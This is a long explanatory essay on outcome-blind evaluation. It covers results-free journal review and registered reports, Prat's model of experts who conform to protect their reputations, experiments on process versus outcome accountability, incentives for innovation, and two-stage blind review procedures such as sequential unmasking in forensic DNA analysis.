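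The guest editors, Findley and colleagues, discussed a real case of this sort. In 2014 two researchers published a study reporting that canvassing had a large and lasting effect on support for gay marriage, and the journal later retracted it over allegations of fraud. The editors wondered whether a journal should have accepted an honest version of the study without seeing its results, since earlier research on persuasion suggested the effect would be small or absent. They did not agree on a standard for deciding.

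The editors did expect authors to adapt. To persuade a sceptical referee that any result will be interesting, an author could choose a question on which two established theories make opposite predictions, such as whether giving local governments more control over spending increases or reduces corruption. An author could also offer a better test of a well-known theory, although referees in the pilot reacted badly to proposals that did only this, or take the next small step in a busy field like research on voter turnout. All three approaches build on existing theory, and the editors thought they would do better under results-free review than a new theory that challenged accepted views. The editors predicted a lot more of what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", work within a framework that a field already accepts.

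The editors disagreed sharply about whether that would be bad. Some welcomed it because they thought political science had too much grand theorising and needed to record patiently which theories had failed. They also expected that someone would always publish ambitious essays. Others feared it would discourage creative work at a time when the discipline had too little to offer on inequality, migration and pandemics.

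Both camps were arguing about a prediction that accepting studies without seeing the results would shift journals towards conventional research. Findley and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, since nobody reviewed the same papers in the ordinary way. Three accepted papers were also too few to show such a shift. The journal's regular editors did not adopt the format afterwards, even as an option.

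### Are registered reports less original?

Registered reports provide more evidence, because many journals now use them. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* counted more than 300 journals offering the format by late 2021, mostly in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) tested whether registered reports improve research and whether they have unintended drawbacks, such as reducing novelty. They asked 353 researchers to review pairs of published papers in psychology and neuroscience. Each pair contained one of 29 registered reports and one of 57 ordinary papers on a similar topic. In about half of the pairs, the two papers shared a first or corresponding author or came from the same journal. Reviewers rated the papers on 19 criteria,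 eight before learning the findings, seven afterwards and four after finishing the whole paper.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that the registered reports scored much higher than the ordinary papers on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. The two kinds did not differ in rated novelty or creativity, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria. This is evidence against the fear that results-blind review fills journals with dull papers.

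The study by Soderberg and colleagues is much weaker evidence about which questions researchers choose. It matched papers by topic, which makes the comparison of quality fairer but removes the differences in topic that worried some of the political scientists. If researchers saved their bold ideas for ordinary journals and submitted their safe ones as registered reports, a comparison of papers on similar topics might not show that. With only 29 registered reports, the sample may also have been too small to detect a modest difference in novelty. The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, describes the study as observational, so the gains in rigour may partly reflect which researchers choose the format.

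*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis received support in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. According to an earlier version of the study, *Positive result rates in psychology*, the ordinary papers came from a search of psychology journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and partial support counted as support.

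A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses and almost never miss a real effect. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have a lower rate because they are less affected by selective publication, false positives or both. Frankel and Kasy's analysis would lead us to expect this benefit from a journal that ignores findings.

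The 44% also bears on conformity, though less directly. If results-blind referees approved only hypotheses that everyone already believed, more of them might have succeeded. But a hypothesis can fail without being adventurous. Some registered reports may repeat earlier studies whose findings were already in doubt, and a failed repetition would count here as a negative result. The figures also don't show how precise the negative results were, so we can't tell how many would have been worth publishing in a leading journal.

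Citations offer another rough check. In its coverage of Soderberg and colleagues, Times Higher Education reported that earlier analyses had found registered reports were cited about as often as other articles. If researchers found registered reports boring, they would probably cite them less. But a modest advance in a crowded field can attract many citations, so similar citation rates don't show that the two formats publish equally original work.

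A randomised trial could separate the effects of the format from those of the researchers who choose it, and Nosek (2022) set out a plan for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. To test the political scientists' worry that blind review leads researchers to choose safer projects, a trial would have to assign researchers to a format before they chose a project. If they already had one in mind, the trial could show only whether blind review changed how they carried it out.

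## Why would someone judged only on their choices play to expectations?

People whose evaluator sees their choices but never the outcomes do best to choose whatever she expects an able person to choose. Their own information may favour something else, but she will never see a bad result that exposes them for ignoring it. This gives a reason for the political science editors' prediction that authors would adapt to results-free review. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modelled experts who care about their reputations and worked out when they conform in this way. In his model, the more likely the evaluator is to see the outcome, the weaker the incentive to conform. Later work found cases in which seeing the outcome makes decisions worse.

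### A fund manager with a reputation to protect

In Prat's model, an expert makes a decision for a principal, who later chooses whether to keep him. The expert is either able or weak, and neither he nor the principal knows which. He receives a private signal about which of two options is right, and able experts receive more accurate signals. The principal then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about his ability from whatever she has seen, and the expert cares only about that belief.

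Holmstrom's principal can protect herself from extra information by committing in advance to a payment for every result. Prat's principal can't do this, because she forms her opinion afterwards and can't promise to ignore anything she has seen.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Prat (2004) illustrated the model with a fund manager who buys either blue chips (shares in large, established companies) or shares in small high-tech firms. Each kind is equally likely to do better, and half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is always correct when high-tech shares are going to do better, but is no better than a coin toss when blue chips are. A weak manager's signal is no better than a coin toss in either case.

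Suppose 800 managers all follow their signals:

| | Able | Weak | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought high-tech, and high-tech did better | 200 | 100 | 2/3 |
| Bought high-tech, but blue chips did better | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Bought blue chips, but high-tech did better | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bought blue chips, and blue chips did better | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

These managers choose correctly 500 times out of 800, or 5/8 of the time.

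Now suppose the investor learns only whether her manager chose correctly. Of the 500 who did, 300 are able, so success raises her belief that he is able from 1/2 to 3/5. Failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and his argument works with either.) A manager who wants a good reputation should therefore try to be right. Honesty is stable because following his signal gives him the best chance of that.

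If the investor also sees which shares a manager bought, she can use all four beliefs in the table. When blue chips do better, she gives him a 1/2 chance of being able whichever shares he bought. When high-tech shares do better, she gives him a 2/3 chance if he bought them and 0 if he didn't. Buying high-tech shares is therefore never worse for his reputation and sometimes much better, so he will buy them even if his signal favours blue chips. Managers then all buy the same shares, so they are right only half the time and the investor learns nothing about who is able.

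Prat proves that partial honesty, in which managers follow their signals only some of the time, is not stable here either. His model leaves open which shares all the managers end up buying. They could all settle on blue chips if the investor would think no better of someone who bought high-tech. But honesty is unstable because managers are tempted to buy high-tech to look able.

### Looking after promising not to

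The investor in this example does better if she commits to not looking at the portfolio. Once the manager has chosen, though, she has good reason to look. Suppose the 800 managers followed their signals because they trusted her not to look. Of the 300 who failed, 100 had bought blue chips when high-tech shares did better, and all 100 are weak. She could see whom to replace by looking at the portfolios. But if managers expect her to look, they will all buy high-tech shares, and she will learn nothing from the portfolios.

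This conflict between what an evaluator wants to see before and after the choice is a general feature of the model. When a choice reveals a lot about ability, a weak expert also has a lot to gain by faking it. The evaluator therefore has the most to gain from looking at the choice afterwards in the same cases where expecting her to look does the most damage.

Prat suggests that the model may help explain why American pension funds earned lower returns on their shares than mutual funds in a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues, even though professional investors monitor pension funds closely. Those investors talk to fund managers about strategy before choosing one, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. The pattern fits the model, but it is weak evidence that managers were conforming, because the two kinds of fund have different clients and may differ in other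 ways.

### When the outcome comes out only sometimes

Outcomes can take years to appear. In Prat's example, a health reform's provisions are public immediately, but for several years voters judge the politicians responsible without knowing whether the reform works.

To study such cases, Prat supposed that the principal sees the expert's choice with probability a and the outcome with probability u. His Proposition 5 (Proposition 4 in the 2005 version) is that for any u, experts will follow their signals only if a is below some limit. This limit never falls as u rises, so the principal can safely look at the choice at least as often when the outcome is more likely to become known.

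The fund manager shows why. Suppose his signal favours blue chips and the investor assumes that managers are honest. The table gives the average belief he can expect her to hold about his ability:

| What the investor sees | If he buys blue chips | If he buys high-tech | Gain from pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.51 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Choice and outcome | 0.33 | 0.56 | +0.22 |
| Choice only | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.27 |
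| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

He will be honest if the expected loss from pretending is at least as large as the expected gain:

(1 − a) × u × 0.089 ≥ a × [u × 0.222 + (1 − u) × 0.267]

With exact fractions, this simplifies to a ≤ 2u ÷ (6 + u). If the outcome is always revealed, the investor can look at up to 29% of portfolios without destroying honesty. If it is revealed half the time, she can look at only 15%.

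Outcome-blind evaluation is the case where u is 0 and a is 1. The left side of the inequality is then zero and the right side is 0.267, so honesty fails. It would also fail for any smaller a above zero, since pretending carries no risk if the outcome never comes out. (Prat states that the limit on a is always above zero, but that requires u to be above zero too.)

The same argument works without the example's numbers. If the investor sees only the choice, a manager whose signal favours blue chips and one whose signal favours high-tech gain the same reputation from buying the same shares. As long as signals affect choices, one choice will usually be better evidence of ability than the other, and every manager will prefer it. If both choices are equally good evidence, managers have no reason to ignore their signals, but the investor can't learn anything about their ability from what they buy.

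*Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) models a similar change in a politician's incentives. If the public sees a policy's consequences, a politician who chose wrongly loses his whole reputation, so his own view of which policy is right matters to him. When the consequences are hidden, his reputation depends on which policy the public believes is right, and he can gain from choosing the wrong policy if the public approves of it.

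### How much harm does hiding the outcome do?

In the original example, seeing the choice is harmful even when the investor also sees the outcome, because able managers are no better than weak ones at recognising when blue chips will do better. Prat shows that if able managers could recognise this at least 75% of the time, managers could be honest even when the investor sees both the choice and the outcome. The table shows how often managers choose correctly in the most honest stable arrangement, both in the original example and in a version where able managers recognise when blue chips will do better 90% of the time.

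| What the investor sees | Able managers guess when blue chips will do better | Able managers are right 90% of the time when blue chips will do better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Choice and outcome | 50% | 72.5% |
| Choice only | 50% | 50% |

In the second version, the investor can safely see every portfolio as long as she also sees the outcome. Honest managers then choose correctly 72.5% of the time, and she learns more about their ability than she would from outcomes alone. If she sees only the portfolio, the managers ignore their signals again.

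The evaluator doesn't need to see every outcome to prevent conformism. In the second version, managers will be honest if the outcome is revealed at least 22% of the time, provided they can't tell in advance when it will be. An organisation that can't follow up every decision might therefore avoid conformism by following up a random sample.

The temptation to pretend is also much weaker in this version. A manager whose signal favours blue chips gains only 0.05 by buying high-tech when nobody will see the outcome, compared with 0.27 in the original example. Prat assumes that managers don't care about the outcome for its own sake, but many people do. In this version, a manager would be honest if he valued a correct choice as much as an 11-point rise in the investor's belief that he is able, compared with an 80-point rise in the original example. So blind evaluation does create a motive to conform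 in the model, but that motive may be too weak to affect someone with even a modest interest in being right.

Prat also assumes that experts don't know how able they are. An expert who did know could use a bold choice to show confidence in his own information. Prat reports that this weakens the motive to conform, but that his main results still hold.

### Is the expected choice always the safe one?

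The model predicts that people will conform to whatever the evaluator takes as a sign of ability, which could be either caution or daring. In the example, managers buy shares in small high-tech firms, a risky choice, because able managers are more likely to receive a signal favouring those shares.

At the kettle company, the expected choice might well be the cautious one, a regional trial. Suppose a trial is right for 70% of new products. Able managers judge correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 70%, whichever choice is right. Able managers will then favour a trial for 66% of products and weak managers for 58%, so asking for a trial is a sign of ability. If the directors see only the choice, not the sales figures, managers will ask for a trial every time and be right for 70% of products. If they followed their own judgement, they would be right for 80%.

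Suppose instead that any manager can tell when a product needs a trial, but it takes talent to recognise one that is ready for a national launch. A national launch would then signal ability, so managers would have a reason to launch nationally even when a product needed a trial.

The same applies to research. If referees think able researchers propose "normal science," Prat's model supports the political science editors' prediction that there will be more of it. If referees instead associate ability with originality, researchers have a reason to propose original studies that they privately expect to fail.

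Prat's expert also has no stake in which option he chooses. Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The roles of reputation and transparency on the behavior of biased experts*, studied an expert who is biased towards one decision but cares about his reputation. They found it best to make public both what the expert contributed and who he is. Prat's case for hiding the choice may therefore not apply to an adviser with a financial interest in the answer.

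### Would a record of the reasons help?

Prat's investor sees which shares the manager bought but not why he bought them. The kettle directors see more because they have their manager's memo. If the investor could see the manager's signal, she would put the chance that he is able at 3/5 if it favoured high-tech shares and 1/3 if it favoured blue chips, whatever he then bought, so he would gain nothing by ignoring it. A complete and accurate record of reasons could therefore make blind evaluation safe.

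An accurate record is hard to get. A manager whose signal favours blue chips still wishes it had favoured high-tech, so he has a reason to alter the record. If he can write whatever he likes, he will buy high-tech shares and attach a persuasive memo, adapting both to the investor's expectations. To prevent this, the record must contain things that are hard to invent, such as raw survey data or notes he had to file before he knew which conclusion he would reach.

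A good record could also show how a manager reached his conclusion. In the example, an able manager who knows that high-tech shares will do better buys the same shares as a weak one who guesses. If their records showed which one knew and which guessed, both would have a reason to do better research and no reason to prefer one kind of share. This works only if the judge can tell good research from a good imitation of it.

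A partial record creates a different problem. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) models an agent whose information is only partly verifiable, and whom a court may punish if he acts and the result is bad. In this model, more precise unverifiable information always improves welfare, but more precise verifiable information can reduce it, because the agent may no longer be willing to take a risk that his full information justifies. The kettle manager could face the same problem. Even if the survey in her file is mildly discouraging, the retailer's confidential tip may make launching at once the right decision. But she can show the directors only the survey, so she may choose the trial.

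When the public knows more about an expert's motives, his incentives can also weaken, because he has an excuse. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, modelled a panel of experts who each have a known reason to favour one conclusion, such as a financial tie, and lose something by reporting against that conclusion. An auditor can check these ties and decides, before the experts report, how much to publish about them afterwards. The public eventually learns the truth and judges each expert's ability.

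If the auditor publishes every expert's tie, the public gives less weight to a report that fits the expert's interests, but it also blames him less for a wrong one. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their interests, an expert gains four times as much reputation by following contrary evidence if the ties stay secret as he does if they are all published, and five times as much if the auditor publishes only how many experts lean each way. With only those totals, the public learns as much about the truth from any given set of reports as it would if it knew every expert's tie.

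### When seeing the outcome makes decisions worse

In Prat's model, seeing the outcome can only help. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, showed that this depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An expert whose reputation depends on being right will choose the option most likely to be right. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, the principal may want him to choose an option that is less likely to be right but does less harm if it is wrong.

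An extension of Prat's model, in which some mistakes do more harm than others, shows how this can happen. Suppose inspectors must decide whether to close each of 1,000 old bridges, of which 300 are dangerous. Half the inspectors are able and half are weak. Able inspectors recognise every dangerous bridge and mistake 10% of safe ones for dangerous. Weak inspectors recognise half of the dangerous bridges and mistake 20% of safe ones for dangerous. Leaving a dangerous bridge open does ten times as much harm as closing a safe one.

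If the city sees only whether an inspector closes a bridge, closing it is a sign of ability, because able inspectors find more dangerous bridges. The inspectors therefore have a reason to close all 1,000 bridges, including 700 safe ones, which does 700 units of harm. If the city also learns which bridges were really dangerous, the inspectors follow their own judgement. They close only 105 safe bridges but leave 75 dangerous ones open. Their decisions are then right for 82% of bridges instead of 30%, but the total harm rises to 855 units.

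Fox and Van Weelden also found that it can be a mistake to look at both the choice and the outcome. When one state of the world is initially much more likely than the other, the principal does best to see only the expert's choice or only its consequences, depending on the case. This challenges any procedure that eventually shows an evaluator everything, at least where the usual answer is nearly always right and experts care mainly about their reputations.

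In their model, observing outcomes still encourages experts to use their information. Garcia-Martinez (2013), in *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth*, found a case in which it discourages them. Some experts in his model are biased and always recommend the same thing, such as leaving financial markets unregulated. Others have perfect information and always report it honestly. An ordinary expert wants people to think he is one of the honest experts and not one of the biased ones.

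Suppose an imperfectly informed expert has evidence that mildly favours leaving the markets alone. If nobody will learn the outcome, he can sometimes recommend that, because perfectly informed experts often do too. If the outcome will be revealed and he turns out to be wrong, the public will know he isn't perfectly informed and will probably take him for a biased expert. He may therefore recommend regulation against his own evidence. For this to happen, his evidence must be weak, and biased experts must be common enough to worry him but not so common that he would avoid their recommendation even if the outcome stayed hidden.

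## Do people judged on their process conform more in experiments?

In some experiments they do. People who had to justify how they made decisions followed the rules too closely, although those judged on results deviated too far. Having to justify their process has improved people's judgement on simple problems. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament, groups scored on accuracy beat groups scored on their reasoning, and groups scored on both did almost as well as those scored on accuracy alone. Judging people by results can also discourage unusual choices, especially if they can lose their jobs over one early failure.

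### Answering for a method or for a result

Psychologists speak of process accountability when people expect to justify how they reached a decision, and of outcome accountability when they expect to answer for the result. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis, describes how experimenters create each kind. For process accountability, they tell participants in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in something like an interview. For outcome accountability, some experimenters ask participants to defend their result, and others only tell them that their evaluation will depend on it. Most organisations mix the two kinds, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

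Both terms describe what a person expects to be judged on, whereas blinding restricts what the judge sees. The kettle directors could tell their manager that only her reasoning counts and then read her memo with the sales figures beside it. She would then be accountable for her process to judges who were not blind to the outcome. Similarly, the supervisors who graded trainee doctors commented almost entirely on the trainees' reasoning but still gave lower grades after bad outcomes.

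A judge who never sees the result can only hold people accountable for their choices or their reasoning. Experiments on process accountability therefore show how people might behave under a blind judge, if they believe the judge will stick to the process. Unlike the fund manager in Prat's model, participants can give their reasons, so the experiments are a gentler test.

### When having to explain helps

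An early comparison, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) summarise the results in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either of two experiments. In the first, it improved calibration, or how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. In the second, it improved discrimination, or how well their judgements separate one kind of case from another. Process accountability also led people to pay more attention to irrelevant information.

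The benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the structure of the problem. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga ran three studies in which people predicted a quantity from several clues. In elemental tasks, each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer. For example, a fast boil might raise a kettle's sales by the same number whatever its price. People held accountable for their process consistently judged better in these tasks than people held accountable for their results. The advantage disappeared in configural tasks, where the effect of one clue depends on another. For example, a fast boil might raise sales only if the kettle is also cheap. De Langhe and colleagues think process accountability makes people weigh clues and add them up more carefully, which helps only when the effect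 of each clue doesn't depend on the others.

Hoffmann and colleagues doubted that it helps even then. They had 144 people in Berlin estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to justify 20 of its 250 training judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. In a later test on new bugs, this group was off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 5.5 for a control group that explained nothing. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a simple additive rule, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured no effect in the first experiment and no benefit in the second. Having to justify a judgement made people slightly less confident in it.

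These results might mean, as Hoffmann and colleagues suggest, that earlier researchers mistook harm from outcome accountability for a benefit of process accountability. But Hoffmann and colleagues paid every participant for accuracy and showed everyone the right answer after each training judgement, so they in effect compared people accountable for results with people accountable for both results and reasons.

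Hoffmann and colleagues scored how much information each person's justifications contained. The score's correlation with performance was only 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second, so a judge who couldn't see outcomes and graded people on how informative their justifications were would have learned very little about who was good at the task.

Support for process accountability also comes from research on project funding, a messier problem for managers than imaginary bugs and other laboratory puzzles. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports an eye-tracking study in which a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes.

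### Sticking to the rule and straying from it

Unlike those studies, *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) measured conformity. Participants learned to predict events from clues that were only partly reliable. Process accountability encouraged them to follow the rules too closely, while outcome accountability encouraged them to depart from the rules too much.

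A simple example shows why both are errors. Suppose a rule predicts which of two things will happen and is right 70% of the time, and nobody can tell in advance when it will fail. Someone who always follows it will be right 70% of the time, but someone who overrides it in a random 30% of cases, hoping to catch the exceptions, will be right only 58% of the time. If conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, someone who keeps following it will be right 40% of the time, while someone who notices the change can predict the opposite and be right 60% of the time.

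This is the most direct experimental support for the criticism that judging people on their process makes them conform. It is also evidence against relying on results alone, because people who answer for results can abandon a good rule after bad luck. Patil and colleagues conclude that which system is better depends on how good the prescribed rule is and how much chance affects the outcome. In two further studies, group norms focused on oneself reduced the excess conformity under process accountability, and group norms focused on others reduced the excess deviation under outcome accountability.

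People can also conform to their judge's opinions. In an early experiment that Sluga describes, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial issues. Those who knew their audience's views leaned towards those views, while those who didn't know them thought about the issues in more complex ways. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his view, accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

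*Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in advertising, adds that people in the same firm may answer to different audiences. Account managers answer to colleagues who like numbers, and creative staff to colleagues who like intuition. Asking everyone to justify a decision can push each group towards the style its colleagues prefer and make agreement harder.

This fits Prat's model, where the manager can conform to the investor's expectations only because he knows what she takes as a sign of ability. It also suggests keeping the judge's preferences secret as a remedy. That would be difficult for the kettle directors, because everyone at the firm knows it usually tries a product in one region first.

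*The effect of process and outcome accountability on individual exploration* challenges the claim that process accountability makes people conform. It predicts that process accountability will lead people to explore new ideas and outcome accountability will lead them to exploit old ones. It bases this prediction on performance pressure, the stakes and demands that people feel in a task. Someone who fears a bad result may prefer whatever worked last time.

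### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gives people little time to learn from results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 forecasters from August 2014 to June 2015. After a 90-minute course in forecasting methods, they estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise each estimate until the question closed.

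The researchers then randomly assigned them to be accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally (hybrid accountability). Half of the process score measured activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from trained raters, who judged how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course. The raters did not see the writer's name or probability, and they judged the explanations before anyone knew the answer, because they were using them to revise their own forecasts. This makes the tournament unusually close to a test of outcome-blind evaluation.

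The table shows the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts. The Brier score measures squared error, with 0 being perfect and 2 the worst possible. For scale, the third column gives the probability someone would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to earn the same score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings of an explanation that led a rater to update |
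|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |

The accuracy group beat the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, and the hybrid group beat the process group by 0.15. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller. The typical process forecaster scored 0.018 worse than the typical accuracy forecaster, and Chang and colleagues found no significant difference on another measure of error. Process and accuracy forecasters did equally well on early questions, but accuracy forecasters did better later. Individual forecasters under hybrid accountability did about as well as those judged only on accuracy.

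Process accountability did have one clear benefit. Raters were more likely to change their minds after reading explanations by people who answered for their process, and 85% of all such changes were improvements. But a change prompted by these explanations improved accuracy no more than one prompted by other explanations. The hybrid group kept most of the extra persuasiveness and lost little accuracy.

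Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to limit forecasters' performance by tying them to standard practice. The results fit that explanation, but other explanations are possible. In every group, forecasters who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate, so the methods themselves were not the problem. Part of the process score rewarded activity alone, which may have distracted people. Forecasters in the accuracy group also received a Brier score whenever a question closed, while those in the process group learned the answers but did not see their Brier scores until the season ended. More of the process group also dropped out (22% of those working alone, against 14% in the accuracy group). The tournament therefore provides good evidence that this kind of process scoring reduced accuracy somewhat, and weaker evidence that conformity was the reason.

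Another group, which was not held accountable, did much worse, scoring 0.411. But Chang and colleagues recruited this group separately and did not train it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accountability. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made performance worse.

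### Does an unusual failure attract more blame?

Critics of outcome accountability can argue that it, too, encourages conformity. If people blame a failed choice more when it was unusual, anyone judged on results has a reason to do what everybody else does.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested something close to this by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had received treatment advice from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, physicians who followed the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it and gave non-standard care. When it had recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no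 similar protection, so those who followed the advice were not clearly worse off.

What counts as unusual also matters. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) describes two men who each gave a lift to a hitchhiker and were robbed. One rarely picked up hitchhikers and the other often did. Most people expected the first man to feel more regret, but expected others to criticise the second man more. Acting out of character did not bring extra blame here, perhaps because people thought picking up strangers was unwise and the second man did it often.

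Neither study can show that seeing the outcome caused the extra blame, because neither compared a bad outcome with a hidden one. A judge may distrust an unusual choice before learning how it ended. Suppose the directors think a conventional launch is 70% likely to have been sound and an unconventional one 50%. As in the earlier example, sound launches succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 40%. After a failure, careful directors should lower these figures to 44% and 25%. They rate the unconventional launch lower after it fails, but they also rated it lower before they knew the result. A success would have raised its figure to 67%, so averaged over successes and failures, their estimate for unconventional launches stays at 50%.

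Even so, careful directors can discourage unusual choices if they use a strict cutoff, such as dismissing any manager whose decision they think less than 40% likely to have been sound. A blind board would keep both managers. A board that sees the figures would dismiss only the unconventional manager after a failure, so a manager who wants to keep her job has a reason to choose the regional trial.

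### Judging by results, but later

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone to try new methods when the first attempt will probably fail. The best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-term success.

The kettle manager can illustrate the idea. Suppose that her usual way of launching products works half the time. A new way has a 35% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise it never works. She could try the new way for a year, keep it if it succeeds, and go back to the usual way if it fails:

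| | Chance of success in year one | Chance of success in year two | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way in both years | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Try the new way first | 35% | 67.5% | 1.025 |

Experimenting is slightly better for the firm even over two years, and much better over ten. But if the directors dismiss her after a failure in the first year, she can expect 0.70 successes if she experiments and 0.75 if she plays safe. If they pay her only for success in the second year, experimenting raises her chance of a bonus from 50% to 67.5%.

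The order of the results is also evidence of what she tried. A success followed by a failure happens 25% of the time if she plays safe, and never if she experiments. A failure followed by a success happens 25% of the time if she plays safe and 32.5% if she experiments. A firm that wants experiments should therefore pay more for a late success than for an early one that did not last. The directors have to commit to this in advance, because a manager who expects them to punish the first failure will play safe. She still needs the first year's sales figures promptly to decide whether to go back to the usual way.

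Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. They started with the previous manager's strategy, which made a reasonable profit in the business district. They could earn more at the school, but only if they experimented to find the right recipe and price. One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half the profits from the last ten only.

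By the final round, 40% of those paid for their results in every round were selling at the school, the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those paid only for their results in the later rounds. The fixed wage is the closest of the three to outcome-blind evaluation, because results never affected what people earned. Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of dismissal for poor early profits discouraged experimenting, and that promising a payment to anyone dismissed reduced this effect.

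## How does a two-stage review lock in a blind verdict, and does it work?

A two-stage review locks in a blind verdict by making judges write it down before they see the withheld information, and by limiting what they can change afterwards. Forensic laboratories, journals and courts use versions of this procedure. It leaves a record of how much the new information changed each judge's verdict. Whether it makes the final verdict more accurate is much less certain, because researchers have mostly studied the bias rather than the remedy, and a journal that planned a randomised trial seems never to have completed it. Looser limits on revision let judges make more justified corrections, but also let more of the bias back in.

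### The steps, and what each one prevents

The kettle company's directors would first decide what to withhold. They should do this before the launch, since anyone who already knows the sales figures may be tempted to hide them only when they are awkward. They would then judge the manager's decision on her memo and market research alone, so that disappointing sales can't make her arguments look weaker than they are.

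Next, each director records a verdict and a level of confidence. Without a record, a director who hears that the kettle failed may sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts. Recording confidence helps because the same reversal can reflect a small or a large change of mind. A director who moves from 55% to 45% confident that the decision was sound has hardly changed her mind, while one who moves from 95% to 45% should explain why.

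The directors see the sales figures only after they have locked in their blind verdict. Revealing the figures lets them use evidence that permanent blinding would waste, and gives the manager less reason to conform.

After the reveal, a director can change her verdict only by adding a note that explains why, and the original stays in place. "The kettle sold badly" would not be a good enough reason. A better one would be that the regional figures exposed a gap in the manager's survey that she could have spotted at the time. Without this rule, directors could quietly replace the blind verdict with the one they would have reached if they had seen the figures first.

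### Evidence first, suspect second

Forensic scientists have worked out such rules in detail, but they withhold background information about the case, or a reference sample such as a suspect's fingerprint, rather than the result of a decision. The analyst eventually has to see the reference sample to compare it with a trace from the crime scene, but knowing the suspect's print could change what the analyst sees in the trace.

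Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe a famous error of this kind. Senior FBI examiners wrongly declared themselves "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, the first examiner marked seven points in the print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's better. The examiners who checked the work already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

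In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed a remedy for bias in DNA analysis. For example, if a sample from a sexual assault contains DNA from the victim and an unknown person, the analyst first interprets it without seeing anyone's profile. She records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed, how likely it is that the test missed a variant, and which variants would include or exclude a person. She then sees the victim's profile, works out what remains, and records again what would include or exclude anyone else. Before she sees a suspect's profile, the laboratory calculates what proportion of people would be included. She then compares the suspects' profiles with the sample. A case manager who knows the background decides what to test and keeps information such as confessions and eyewitness reports from her.

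The order protects the statistics as well as the comparison. Suppose one person in 1,000 fits the description she wrote down. If she then sees that the suspect lacks one of the variants and decides the test must have missed it, she has widened the description, and perhaps one person in 100 now fits. Still reporting one in 1,000 would make the match look ten times rarer than it is.

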